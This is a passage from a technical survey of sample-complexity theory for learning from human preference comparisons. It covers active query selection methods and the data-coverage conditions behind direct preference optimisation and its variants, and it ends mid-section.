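This result requires α > 0, so the data must cover every parameter direction, not just those relevant to the comparator. The matrix is a sum of N rank-one terms, so α is zero whenever there are fewer comparisons than parameters, as is usual for large neural networks. Chen and colleagues defend the condition with a four-trajectory example in which α = 0 and the pessimistic MLE fails. But the best trajectory in that example never appears in the data. If the best trajectory were one of the three that do appear, pessimism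 would succeed with enough data even though α = 0.

The parameters must also lie in a small ball. The proof ends in a quadratic inequality that allows either a very small or a very large error, and only a limit on the ball's radius rules out the large one. With the smoothness constants fixed, the largest permitted radius falls at least as fast as 1/d². So although the theorem is tighter than the earlier parameter bound, it doesn't replace FREEHAND's guarantee for general classes.

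A second version of the bound evaluates the gradients at the learned parameters, so the learner can compute α and look for new pairs that increase it. In a simulated running task with 84 reward parameters, Chen and colleagues started from 100 comparisons and a reward model that predicted 73% of preferences correctly. Adding 50 random samples raised the model's accuracy to 77%, while adding 50 chosen to increase α raised it to 96%.

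## Choosing which comparisons to ask for, 2023 to 2026

The offline bounds depend on the coverage of a fixed set of labelled pairs. A learner that chooses which pairs to have labelled must create that coverage itself, and the theory concerns how few labels it needs to do so.

### A fixed plan of questions

The simplest case is a contextual bandit with linear rewards and a pool of n possible questions, each consisting of a prompt and two answers. Let z be the difference between the features of the two answers. If the learner spends a fraction $\lambda_z$ of its labels on question z, the data covariance is $V(\lambda) = \sum_z \lambda_z zz^\top$, and the uncertainty about the reward difference in question z is proportional to $\|z\|_{V(\lambda)^{-1}}$. This quantity doesn't depend on the labels, so the learner can choose all the fractions before asking anything. Statisticians call this optimal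 experimental design. A G-optimal design minimises the largest uncertainty in the pool,

$$\min_\lambda \max_z \|z\|^2_{V(\lambda)^{-1}},$$

while a D-optimal design minimises the volume of the confidence ellipsoid. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two criteria select the same designs and that the minimum is exactly d. Finding the fractions is a convex problem.

Suppose d = 2 and the pool has 10,000 prompts. The feature difference is (1, 0) for 9,999 of them and (−1/2, √3/2) for the last. With only two directions, $\|z\|^2_{V^{-1}}$ is the reciprocal of that direction's share of the labels. If the learner picks prompts uniformly at random, the value is about 1 for the common direction and 10,000 for the rare one. The optimal plan gives each direction half the labels, which makes both values 2. It therefore needs 1/5,000 as many labels as uniform sampling to learn the rare prompt's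 reward difference to a given accuracy.

A fixed plan also has a statistical advantage. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, use a confidence bound that applies when the questions don't depend on earlier answers. Combined with the value d for the optimal design, it implies that about

$$\frac{\kappa\, d\log(n/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

labels determine all n reward differences to accuracy ε, with κ rather than κ². Once questions depend on earlier answers, the labels are no longer independent given the questions, and the usual proofs have to control every direction at once. This costs another factor of d. However, the bound for fixed plans only applies after a start-up phase of at least 115κd² labels, which is about 58,000 for d = 10 and κ = 5.1.

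Zhao and Jun argue that G- and D-optimal designs waste labels because they are based only on the width of each confidence interval. If an interval is wide but lies entirely above zero, the learner already knows which answer is better. Their design therefore divides each uncertainty by the size of the reward difference, $|z^\top\theta^*|$. In the two-direction example, if the reward differences are 1 for the common prompts and 0.1 for the rare one, this design assigns about 99% of the labels to the rare prompt. It needs about half as many labels as an even split to get both signs right. The true differences are unknown, so the learner has to approximate this design as labels arrive.

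Their goal is to predict the better answer for every pair in the pool, which makes sense for a reward model that has to rank many answers but can waste labels when training a policy. Choosing the worse of two answers whose rewards differ by 0.001 lowers the reward by only 0.001, but determining which is better takes millions of labels.

### Prompts that random sampling misses

Developers usually pick the prompts for annotation at random. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proves that random selection can leave a constant gap. The proof uses the two feature differences above and sets θ\* so that the first answer is better by log(N − 1) for every prompt, where N is now the number of prompts. For N = 10,000, the margin is 9.2, so each label is correct with probability 0.9999.

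Suppose the learner draws 100 prompts at random. With probability 98%, it never draws the rare prompt and every label is correct. The MLE, restricted to vectors no longer than θ\*, then puts all its weight on the first feature. The rare prompt has a value of −1/2 for that feature, so on that prompt the learner predicts a difference of −9.2 instead of 9.2 and picks the worse answer. With one correctly answered question of each kind, the MLE would have equaled θ\* exactly.

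Das and colleagues measure the gap at the worst prompt. The average loss over all 10,000 prompts is only about 0.0009, and the gap is constant only while the number of labels is far below the number of prompts. The gap still matters if a rare prompt is important, such as one about a medical emergency.

Their algorithm, Active Preference Optimization, repeats three steps for T rounds:

1. Fit the MLE $\hat\theta_t$ to the labels so far.
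2. Weight each past question by the slope of the sigmoid at its estimated reward difference, and add up the weighted matrices $zz^\top$, plus a small multiple of the identity, to get $H_t$.
3. Over all prompts and all pairs of answers, find the question with the largest $\|z\|_{H_t^{-1}}$ and ask it.

The final policy is greedy with respect to the average of the estimates. If θ\* has length at most B, its gap at the worst prompt is at most of order

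$$B^{3/2}\,d\,\sqrt{\kappa/T}$$

up to logarithms, so the number of labels grows as κd²/ε². The proof is short. No pair of answers is ever more uncertain than the pair that the learner asks about, and the elliptical potential bound limits how long those pairs can stay uncertain. The weights in step 2 are the reason for κ instead of κ², because they take into account that near-certain labels have low variance. In the 10,000-prompt example κ is about 100 million, so this upper bound exceeds 1,000 at T = 100 and doesn't prove that the algorithm succeeds there, although its selection rule does find the rare prompt almost immediately.

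In experiments, Das and colleagues used a simplified version that selects comparisons in batches. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to judge them. The reward model was more accurate when trained on 5% of the 5,000 comparisons, chosen actively, than on 40% chosen at random. On a dialogue dataset, the policy trained with active selection beat the one trained with random selection 60% to 40%. The researchers had deliberately filled more than half of the dialogue training set with near-ties, which makes active selection more valuable than on ordinary data.

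### Asking only when the answer is in doubt

A deployed system has to respond to whatever prompts users send, so its only choice may be whether to ask for a comparison. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for general reward classes and allows an adversary to choose the contexts. Its algorithm, AURORA, keeps the set of functions consistent with the answers so far and lists every action that is best under at least one of them. If the list has one action, the algorithm plays it and asks nothing. Otherwise it draws two actions from the list and asks for a comparison. It draws them uniformly until its estimated regret reaches order √T, then favours the actions that look best.

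Let Δ be the smallest reward difference, over all contexts, between the best action and any other. Let A be the number of actions, E the eluder dimension of the function class at scale Δ, and β the squared radius of the confidence set. With high probability,

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \tilde O\Big(\min\Big\{\sqrt{AT\beta},\ \frac{A^2\beta^2E}{\Delta}\Big\}\Big), \qquad \mathrm{Queries}(T) = \tilde O\Big(\min\Big\{T,\ \frac{A^3\beta^3E^2}{\Delta^2}\Big\}\Big).$$

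If the gap Δ is positive, both quantities eventually grow only logarithmically with T, even if the learner doesn't know Δ. Whenever the list still has two actions, some consistent function ranks the wrong one first, while the true function puts the best action ahead of it by at least Δ. The two functions therefore disagree by at least Δ, and the eluder dimension limits how often that can happen.

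Sekhari and colleagues also prove that the dependence on T and Δ can't be improved in general. For any algorithm whose worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{AT}$, there is a problem with $\Delta = \sqrt{A/T}$ on which it makes at least on the order of $A/\Delta^2$ queries. The bound's other factors are probably loose. Reward differences are at most 1 in their setting, so κ is at most 5.1, but β can grow as κ² and the query bound as κ⁶, a factor of up to about 17,000. For linear rewards, β is also proportional to d, so the query bound grows as $A^3d^5/\Delta^2$.

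In practice, one context with a near-tie is enough to make Δ almost zero, so the second version of the theorem lets some contexts have small gaps. If $T_\varepsilon$ rounds have a gap below ε, the query bound gains a term $T_\varepsilon^2\beta/A$. The square can make this term large even when near-ties are rare. If 1% of a million rounds are near-ties, $T_\varepsilon^2$ is 100 million, and with only a few actions the bound is no better than querying every round.

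For tasks with H steps, Sekhari and colleagues run one copy of AURORA per step. The judge compares two actions by how well the judge's own policy would do afterwards, which is easier than imagining optimal behaviour. Regret relative to that policy and the number of queries are both at most H times their single-step bounds. The learner can outperform the judge, because someone who can't act perfectly may still recognise which of two next steps is better.

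Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, remove the dependence on the number of actions for linear rewards. In each round, their Active Proximal Policy Optimization draws a baseline action uniformly at random and finds the action with the highest optimistic advantage over it. If the uncertainty about this pair, $\|z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, is below a threshold Γ, the learner plays the pair without asking. Otherwise it draws the first action from its current policy, asks for a label, and shifts the policy towards actions with high optimistic estimates. The bounds are

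$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \tilde O\big(d^2/\Delta\big), \qquad \mathrm{Queries}(T) = \tilde O\big(d^2/\Delta^2\big).$$

The published bounds omit κ, but according to the proof, both contain κ². With d = 10, Δ = 0.1 and κ = 5.1, that means about 260,000 queries, ignoring constant factors.

With the threshold Γ, the learner incurs no regret in rounds where it asks no question. If the confidence margin is $\gamma\|z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, the chosen action's advantage is overestimated by at most $2\gamma\Gamma$. When Γ is small enough that $2\gamma\Gamma < \Delta$, the action is less than Δ worse than the best one, so by the definition of Δ it must be the best. The learner therefore has to know Δ to set Γ. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values, but the theorem doesn't cover that.

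These regret bounds are not comparable with AURORA's. Ji and colleagues count only the loss from the first action, reasoning that a user shown two answers will take the better one, whereas Sekhari and colleagues count the loss from both. Counting both here would generally make the regret grow linearly in T, because the baseline action is random in every round, even after the learner stops asking questions.

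Ji and colleagues also tested a practical method, ADPO, on a language model with 7 billion parameters, though the theorem doesn't apply to it. ADPO uses a human label only when the model's estimated rewards for the two responses are close, and otherwise trains on the model's own prediction. (The paper prints the inequality in this rule the wrong way round, but the query counts fit this description.) With 32,000 human labels, ADPO averaged 59.0 over six benchmarks, compared with 58.7 for ordinary training on all 62,000 labels and 57.3 before either kind of training. It did worse than ordinary training on three of the six. A version that discarded the pairs the model was confident about, instead of training on its predictions, averaged about 58.5 even with more human labels, so the self-generated labels account for much of the benefit.

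### Exploring first and asking later

When a task has many steps, the learner also has to find trajectories worth comparing. The optimistic online algorithms run two policies, ask for a label, update and repeat, so a judge has to be available throughout. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate exploration from labelling. Their algorithm, REGIME, has four steps:

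1. Explore without any reward until the estimated transition probabilities are accurate under every policy. REGIME uses an existing exploration method for this.
2. Use the estimates to compute the average features $\phi(\pi)$ of each policy. Pick the two policies whose difference $x = \phi(\pi^0)-\phi(\pi^1)$ has the largest $\|x\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, add $xx^\top$ to Σ, and repeat N times.
3. Run each pair of policies once in the real environment.
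4. Ask for all N labels together, fit the MLE $\hat\theta$, and return the policy with the highest estimated reward.

Step 2 is a greedy form of optimal design, with policies in place of prompts. Because it uses no labels, the same trajectories can be used to learn several rewards, and many annotators can work in parallel.

The returned policy $\hat\pi$ needs no pessimism. Ignoring errors in the transition model,

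$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \langle\phi(\pi^*)-\phi(\hat\pi),\,\theta^*-\hat\theta\rangle \;\le\; \|\phi(\pi^*)-\phi(\hat\pi)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\;\|\theta^*-\hat\theta\|_{\Sigma}.$$

The first factor is at most of order $\sqrt{d/N}$, because step 2 always picks the most uncertain pair of policies and the elliptical potential bound forces that uncertainty down. The second is of order $\kappa\sqrt d$. The gap is therefore of order $\kappa d/\sqrt N$, and REGIME needs

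$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{\kappa^2d^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)$$

labels, times H⁵ if the bounds on the features and parameters are constants. (The paper defines κ with $e^{2r_{\max}}$, where $e^{r_{\max}}$ is enough.)

For tabular problems, Zhan and colleagues compare REGIME with the online algorithm of Pacchiano, Saha and Lee. Ignoring factors of H, both need on the order of $(S^2Ad+\kappa^2d^2)/\varepsilon^2$ pairs of trajectories, but the online algorithm needs a label for every pair. With 100 states, 10 actions and d = 10, REGIME's label bound is about 390 times smaller if rewards range up to 1. If they range up to 5, κ²d² is the larger term and REGIME's label bound is only about 30% smaller.

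In linear Markov decision processes, a second version of REGIME removes the dependence on the number of states. It needs the same number of labels, but the number of exploratory trajectories grows at least as d⁵. A third version assumes known transitions and uses comparisons between single actions, which replaces κ with the smaller $\kappa_A$, as in the offline setting.

*Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2024) finds a similar separation for algorithms that improve a policy by repeated gradient steps. Evaluating each new policy takes many trajectories, but only estimating the reward requires labels, so queries are a small fraction of all samples. In a simulated tabular task, the algorithm in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) needed about 70 teacher queries to learn a policy within 0.02 of the optimum, compared with about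 200 for a passive learner.

Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (2025) starts from an offline set of comparisons and then explores online. Like Dueling Posterior Sampling, it draws from a posterior to choose which policies to compare. Its guarantee bounds the simple Bayesian regret, which is the expected gap in value between the final policy and the optimal one, averaged over problems drawn from the prior. Unlike cumulative regret, this doesn't count the bad policies run during exploration. However, a bound on the average doesn't guarantee anything for one particular problem, and exact posteriors usually take too much computation.

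### Questions on top of recorded data

All of these multi-step methods require the learner to run its own policies. Pace and colleagues study a learner that has only recorded trajectories and can ask a judge $N_p$ questions. The obvious approach is to ask about pairs of recorded trajectories, chosen either at random or where the plausible reward functions disagree most. The resulting bound includes a coverage coefficient for rewards, $C_R$, which can grow exponentially with the horizon, as in the bound for FREEHAND. Choosing pairs by disagreement multiplies the reward term by a factor α ≤ 1, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that α is below 1.

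Their alternative, Sim-OPRL, asks about simulated trajectories:

1. Fit a transition model to the recorded data, with a confidence set around it, and choose a pessimistic model from that set.
2. For every reward function that fits the answers so far, find the best policy in the pessimistic model. These are the candidate policies.
3. Pick the two candidates whose simulated trajectories have the most uncertain preference, simulate one trajectory from each, and ask the judge to compare them.
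4. After $N_p$ answers, return the policy with the best worst-case value over the remaining rewards and transition models.

The learner is optimistic about rewards, because any policy that might be best deserves a question. It is pessimistic about transitions, because no answer from the judge can correct a wrong model of the environment. Theorem 6.1 bounds the gap, with high probability, by

$$\underbrace{HR_{\max}C_T\sqrt{\frac{c\log(H\mathcal N_T/\delta)}{N_o}}}_{\varepsilon_T} \;+\; 2\kappa\sqrt{\frac{c\log(\mathcal N_R/\delta)}{N_p}},$$

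where $N_o$ is the number of recorded transitions, $\mathcal N_T$ and $\mathcal N_R$ are bracketing numbers, c is a constant and $C_T$ measures how well the data cover the best policy's individual steps. Since labels reduce only the second term, a gap of ε takes a number of labels proportional to $1/(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_T)^2$, which quadruples when $\varepsilon_T$ rises from zero to half of ε.

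The coefficient $C_R$ disappears because the learner no longer depends on which complete trajectories are in the dataset. In the earlier two-step process, the data contain only left-right and right-left, so no comparison of recorded trajectories shows what going left twice is worth. But the data cover every step, so the learner can use the model to simulate left-left and ask about it. The proof splits the gap into the error from using the model and the reward error inside the model. The reward error involves only policies that the learner can simulate, and the questions in step 3 are about exactly those policies.

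However, the theorem can't be right as stated, because its bound has no term for the difficulty of exploration. Suppose a one-step problem has a million actions, one worth 1 and the rest worth nothing, and the reward class has one function for each action that could be the valuable one. The log of the class's size is only about 14, so the bound implies that a few thousand labels are enough, constants aside. But each question involves only two actions, so the learner would need hundreds of thousands of questions to try them all. Whatever the constant, a large enough number of actions produces the same contradiction. Online bounds account for this through the eluder dimension, which is about a million here.

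Simulation still does better in the experiments. Pace and colleagues counted the labels needed to come within 20 points of the optimum on a scale from 0 to 100, averaging over six runs. The online method, which they included for reference, ran its policies in the true environment.

| Task | Most uncertain recorded pairs | Sim-OPRL | Online method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star (small tabular problem) | 30 | 4 | 4 |
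| Gridworld | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Simulated running | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Removing pessimism about transitions, from either the learner's simulations or its choice of final policy, reduced performance in the Star task. These experiments used small ensembles of neural networks instead of the confidence sets, so they don't test the theorem directly. They also used simulated judges, which can judge artificial trajectories without difficulty. Clinicians might find this harder, although Pace and colleagues point out that showing experts synthetic patients also protects real patients' privacy.

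*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) returns to asking about recorded trajectories. It trains several reward models on the labels collected so far, and a value function for each. It then picks the two trajectories for which two of these value functions disagree most about the difference in value. This is meant to identify the best policy without using labels to learn the rewards of trajectories that no good policy would produce. After the last label, the method shortens the planning horizon wherever the value estimates disagree, as a form of pessimism.

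The main theorem concerns an idealised version for infinite trajectories with discount factor γ, where 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of the horizon. With N recorded trajectories and K labels, the gap is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C^\dagger\,\ell_N}{N}} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,E\,\ell_K}{(1-\gamma)K}}.$$

Here $C^\dagger$ measures per-step coverage, and E is the eluder dimension of the class of reward differences, which has $|\Delta\mathcal R|$ members. The factor $\ell_N$ is the logarithm of the product of N and the sizes of the value-function and policy classes, and $\ell_K$ is the logarithm of $K|\Delta\mathcal R|$. So this bound includes the exploration term that is missing for Sim-OPRL. But in the idealised version the learner runs its two chosen policies to generate the trajectories for each question, which an offline learner can't do.

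Another theorem covers the case where questions can only be about recorded trajectories. It adds a third term to the bound, $\sqrt{C\log(N|\Delta\mathcal R|)/(N(1-\gamma))}$, where C is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the best policy visits a state to how often the data do. The paper omits the proof of this term, and the result conflicts with the left-right example. The data in that example satisfy the theorem's coverage conditions, so the gap should vanish as N and K grow, but no question about recorded trajectories can show whether going left twice is good. A correct version would need some form of coverage for whole trajectories.

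Yang and colleagues gave each method ten labels per task. On ten robot manipulation tasks, OPRIDE averaged 67, the best earlier method averaged 57, and a method that selects questions on which reward models disagree averaged 30. (The paper reports OPRIDE's average as 65.3, which doesn't match its individual scores.) On six maze tasks, the lead over the best earlier method was smaller, 57 to 53. The choice of questions mattered a great deal in some tasks. On a peg-insertion task, OPRIDE scored 79, while the same form of pessimism scored 14 with random questions and 10 with questions on which reward models disagreed. On a pushing task, though, training with every reward set to zero scored 57.5, close to OPRIDE's 59.1, so a high score on that task is weak evidence that the labels helped.

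### What the guarantees require

REGIME, Sim-OPRL and the idealised OPRIDE all search for the pair of policies with the greatest disagreement. Dynamic programming fails for this search for the same reason as in the optimistic online algorithms, and none of the three has an efficient algorithm for it. The single-step methods avoid the problem when the learner can list all the actions. The table omits constants, logarithms, H and the bounds on features and parameters, except where a logarithm measures the size of a class.

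| Method | Labels | Access to the environment | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed optimal design, H = 1 | $\kappa d\log(n/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ after start-up | Only a pool of questions | Convex problem |
| Active Preference Optimization, H = 1 | $\kappa d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | Only a pool of questions | Search through the pool |
| AURORA, H = 1 | $\min\{T,\,A^3\beta^3E^2/\Delta^2\}$ | Acts in every round | Must find every action that might be best; convex for linear rewards, hard for neural networks |
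| Active Proximal Policy Optimization, H = 1 | $\kappa^2d^2/\Delta^2$, with Δ known | Acts in every round | Search through the actions |
| REGIME | $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | Runs its own policies; transitions unknown | Intractable search over pairs of policies |
| REGIME with action comparisons | $\kappa_A^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ per step | Runs its own policies; transitions known | Intractable search over pairs of policies |
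| Sim-OPRL | $\kappa^2\log\mathcal N_R/(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_T)^2$, without the cost of exploration | None; simulates in a learned model | Intractable search over pairs of policies |
| OPRIDE, main theorem | $\kappa E\log\lvert\Delta\mathcal R\rvert/\varepsilon^2$, given enough recorded data | Runs its own policies | Intractable search over pairs of policies |

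## Direct preference optimisation and its coverage, 2023 to 2025

Developers who fine-tune language models rarely compute confidence sets. They usually fit a reward to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, then maximise that reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model before preference training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. DPO is much simpler to run, but it needs data with better coverage.

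### From the regularised optimum to a loss

For a prompt x and an answer y, the KL-regularised objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big].$$

Define the policy

$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for r gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. Substituting it into the objective leaves

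$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb E_x[\log Z(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero when π = $\pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the best policy.

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it impractical to compute. But it is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels in a reward difference, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences. DPO therefore minimises

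$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\pi(x_i,y_i^+) - \hat r_\pi(x_i,y_i^-)\big), \qquad \hat r_\pi(x,y) = \beta\big[\log\pi(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big],$$

where $y_i^+$ is the answer that the judge preferred and $y_i^-$ the other one.

DPO fits a reward by maximum likelihood as usual, but the candidate rewards have the form $\hat r_\pi = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, called the policy's implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form is fully general under mild conditions, because every reward function differs from some policy's implicit reward only by a constant for each prompt. If the policy class contains exactly the policies $\pi_r$ for a given class of rewards, DPO and the two-stage method return the same policy.

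DPO therefore shares the MLE's main weakness. It is accurate for typical pairs in the data but can be badly wrong about rare answers. A small β amplifies these errors. With β = 0.05, a common setting, overestimating an answer's reward by 0.5 multiplies its odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

### Answers outside the data

In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) give a small example in which the DPO loss does not determine a unique policy. Three answers a, b and c have rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which a beats b. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives a and b equal probability, the loss is $\log(1+(\pi(b)/\pi(a))^\beta)$. This is minimised by any policy that never answers b and sometimes answers a, including one that gives the worst answer, c, half the time.

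Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, show that more labels need not solve this. In their counterexample, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ generates answers 1 and 2 but never answer 3. Another policy can multiply the best regularised policy's probabilities for answers 1 and 2 by the same factor below 1 and give the remaining probability to answer 3. The ratio between answers 1 and 2 is unchanged, so comparisons between them cannot reveal the shift. When β = 0.05, answer 3 can receive 18% of the probability even if the implicit reward must be within 0.01 of the true reward on answers 1 and 2.

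The regularised objective is then −∞, because the policy gives an answer that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ never gives, but the loss in expected reward is at most 18% of the reward range. Language models give every answer some probability, so in practice the penalty would be large but finite. The proposition shows that such a policy fits the data, but not that training will find it.

The two-stage method avoids this failure because its policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so answer 3 keeps a probability of zero as long as the learned reward is finite. Song and colleagues call this method online because the policy generates answers during training. But the method is still offline learning as defined earlier, because the learned reward scores those answers and the judge provides no new labels.

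Their positive results use two coverage conditions:

- Global coverage requires $\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) \le C_{\text{glo}}$ for every policy, prompt and answer.
- Partial coverage requires the ratio to be at most $C_{\text{KL}}$, but only for policies whose KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is at most 2R′/β. If the learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′, the two-stage policy always satisfies this limit.

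Let ε be the mean squared error of the learned reward on the data. This error is of order κ²/N times the log of the class size. The regularised gap is of order $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt\varepsilon$ for DPO and $C_{\text{KL}}\sqrt\varepsilon$ for the two-stage method.

The conditions differ sharply for answers that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ never gives, but they can differ little for answers that are merely rare. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit on the KL divergence is 40. Every policy satisfies that limit unless some answer's probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is below $e^{-40}$, or about 4 in 10¹⁸. Even with a limit of 1, a policy can raise an answer's probability from one in a million to 9.5%, so $C_{\text{KL}}$ is at least 95,000, compared with a $C_{\text{glo}}$ of at least a million. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence allows enormous ratios, and they conjecture that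 the two-stage method has no useful single-policy guarantee. Both coefficients also treat a whole answer as one action, and later work examines whether coverage of single steps is enough for DPO.

### Adding fresh samples for the penalty

Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), the method that Song and colleagues propose, minimises

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

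and estimates the second term from answers that the current policy generates. These samples need no labels and no reward model. They reveal when the policy has moved probability to answers outside the data, which the DPO loss can't detect. The guarantee applies to an idealised version that enforces KL ≤ 2R′/β as a hard limit, and it replaces DPO's $C_{\text{glo}}$ with $C_{\text{KL}}$.

On a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, a model with 2.8 billion parameters had a win rate of 50.5% with HyPO and 44.4% with DPO, as judged by GPT-4. Its KL divergence from the reference was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO. In a chat experiment, HyPO scored 8.09 on the benchmark MT-Bench and DPO scored 7.75, but the model had scored 8.10 before either kind of training. HyPO also included a length penalty in that experiment, so the KL term may not explain the whole difference from DPO. Training took 18 hours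 with HyPO and 3 with DPO. Song and colleagues report that the two-stage method still achieves higher win rates on summarisation.

Moving probability to answers outside the data can be correct. Suppose three answers have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1) and rewards 1, 5.5 and 10, and the data compare only the first two. The third answer's features differ from the second's by the same amount as the second's differ from the first's, so a linear model correctly infers that the third is best. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, the third answer's probability rises from 33% to 99%, while both answers in the data become less likely. (Song and colleagues print the reward weights in the opposite order, which would make the third answer the worst.) Practitioners have often seen DPO lower the probability of both preferred and rejected answers, and this example shows that such a fall can be harmless,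 provided the features justify the extrapolation.

### When the reward is simpler than the policy

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two methods for rewards that are linear in $d_R$ features and policies that are log-linear in $d_P$ features, meaning $\pi_\theta(y|x)\propto e^{\langle\psi(x,y),\theta\rangle}$. They assume exact optimisation and data that cover every feature direction. Leaving out the coverage and κ factors, the gap in the regularised objective is of order

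$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{N}}\ \text{ for the two-stage method}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta N}\ \text{ for DPO.}$$

Nika and colleagues present both as minimax rates, with matching lower bounds. When the gap is measured in reward without the KL penalty, each bound gains a term of up to $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ because of the penalty.

A small β reduces this term but increases the other term in DPO's bound. A β of order $\sqrt{d_P/N}$ balances the two and gives a gap of the same order. The two-stage method is therefore better when the reward has fewer features than the policy. With 10,000 labels, 10 reward features and 1,000 policy features, the bounds are about 0.03 for the two-stage method and 0.3 for DPO. Nika and colleagues expect such differences mainly in tasks with many steps, where a simple reward can require a complicated policy. They also extend the bounds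 to tasks with deterministic transitions.

When DPO and the two-stage method use the same features and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is log-linear with parameter $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, setting $\omega = \beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$ turns the DPO loss into the loss for fitting a linear reward with parameter ω. The two methods then return the same policy, unless the limits on the parameters prevent it. For a fixed β and a large N, DPO still has the better bound, because 1/N shrinks faster than 1/√N. This apparent advantage must come from the analysis, since the same policy has the same gap. Later work proves rates faster than 1/√N for two-stage methods under the regularised objective.

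Nika and colleagues also consider rewards that aren't linear. If the best linear approximation is off by up to $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$, the two-stage bound grows by $2\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$, which more data can't remove. DPO's bound grows by the smaller of $2\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ and a term of order $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\|\pi^*_\beta)$, where $\pi^*_\beta$ is the regularised optimum and $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is its best log-linear approximation. They conclude that shrinking $\beta$ as $N$ grows can remove this error for DPO, if the KL divergence stays bounded.

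That condition often fails. For example, a prompt may have two answers whose rewards differ by 0.1 but whose policy features are identical, with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ giving them equal probability. DPO then chooses each answer half the time for every β and N, so its expected reward is always 0.05 below that of the better answer. As β shrinks, the KL divergence grows as 0.05/β, so β times the divergence tends to 0.05 instead of zero.

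### The curvature of the loss

DPO's bounds contain κ because the logistic loss flattens out at large differences. If a loss has curvature of at least m on the relevant range, and the expected loss is within e of its minimum, the mean squared error of the fitted differences is at most 2e/m. For the logistic loss, m is only 1/κ, so when the differences are large, the fitted values can be far off even if the expected loss is close to its minimum.

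Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses a squared loss instead:

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}{\pi(y^-|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

The IPO loss has a curvature of 2 in the log-ratio everywhere. In the example with one comparison between a and b, DPO pushes π(a)/π(b) to infinity, whereas IPO stops at $e^{1/(2\beta)}$, or about 148 for β = 0.1.

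However, the squared loss also changes what the policy learns. If one answer beats another with probability p, a log-ratio of (p − ½)/β minimises the expected loss for that pair. IPO therefore treats win probabilities as if they were rewards. Reward differences of 5 and 10 become 0.493 and 0.49995, so the method avoids κ by barely distinguishing such differences. Curvature can't make up for missing coverage either. The loss determines only the ratio between a and b, so c can still receive most of the probability. Song and colleagues prove a counterexample for IPO like the one for DPO.

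### A stronger penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, obtain a single-policy guarantee with a small change to DPO. Let $z = \pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. Their method, χPO, replaces log z in the DPO loss with

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z$$

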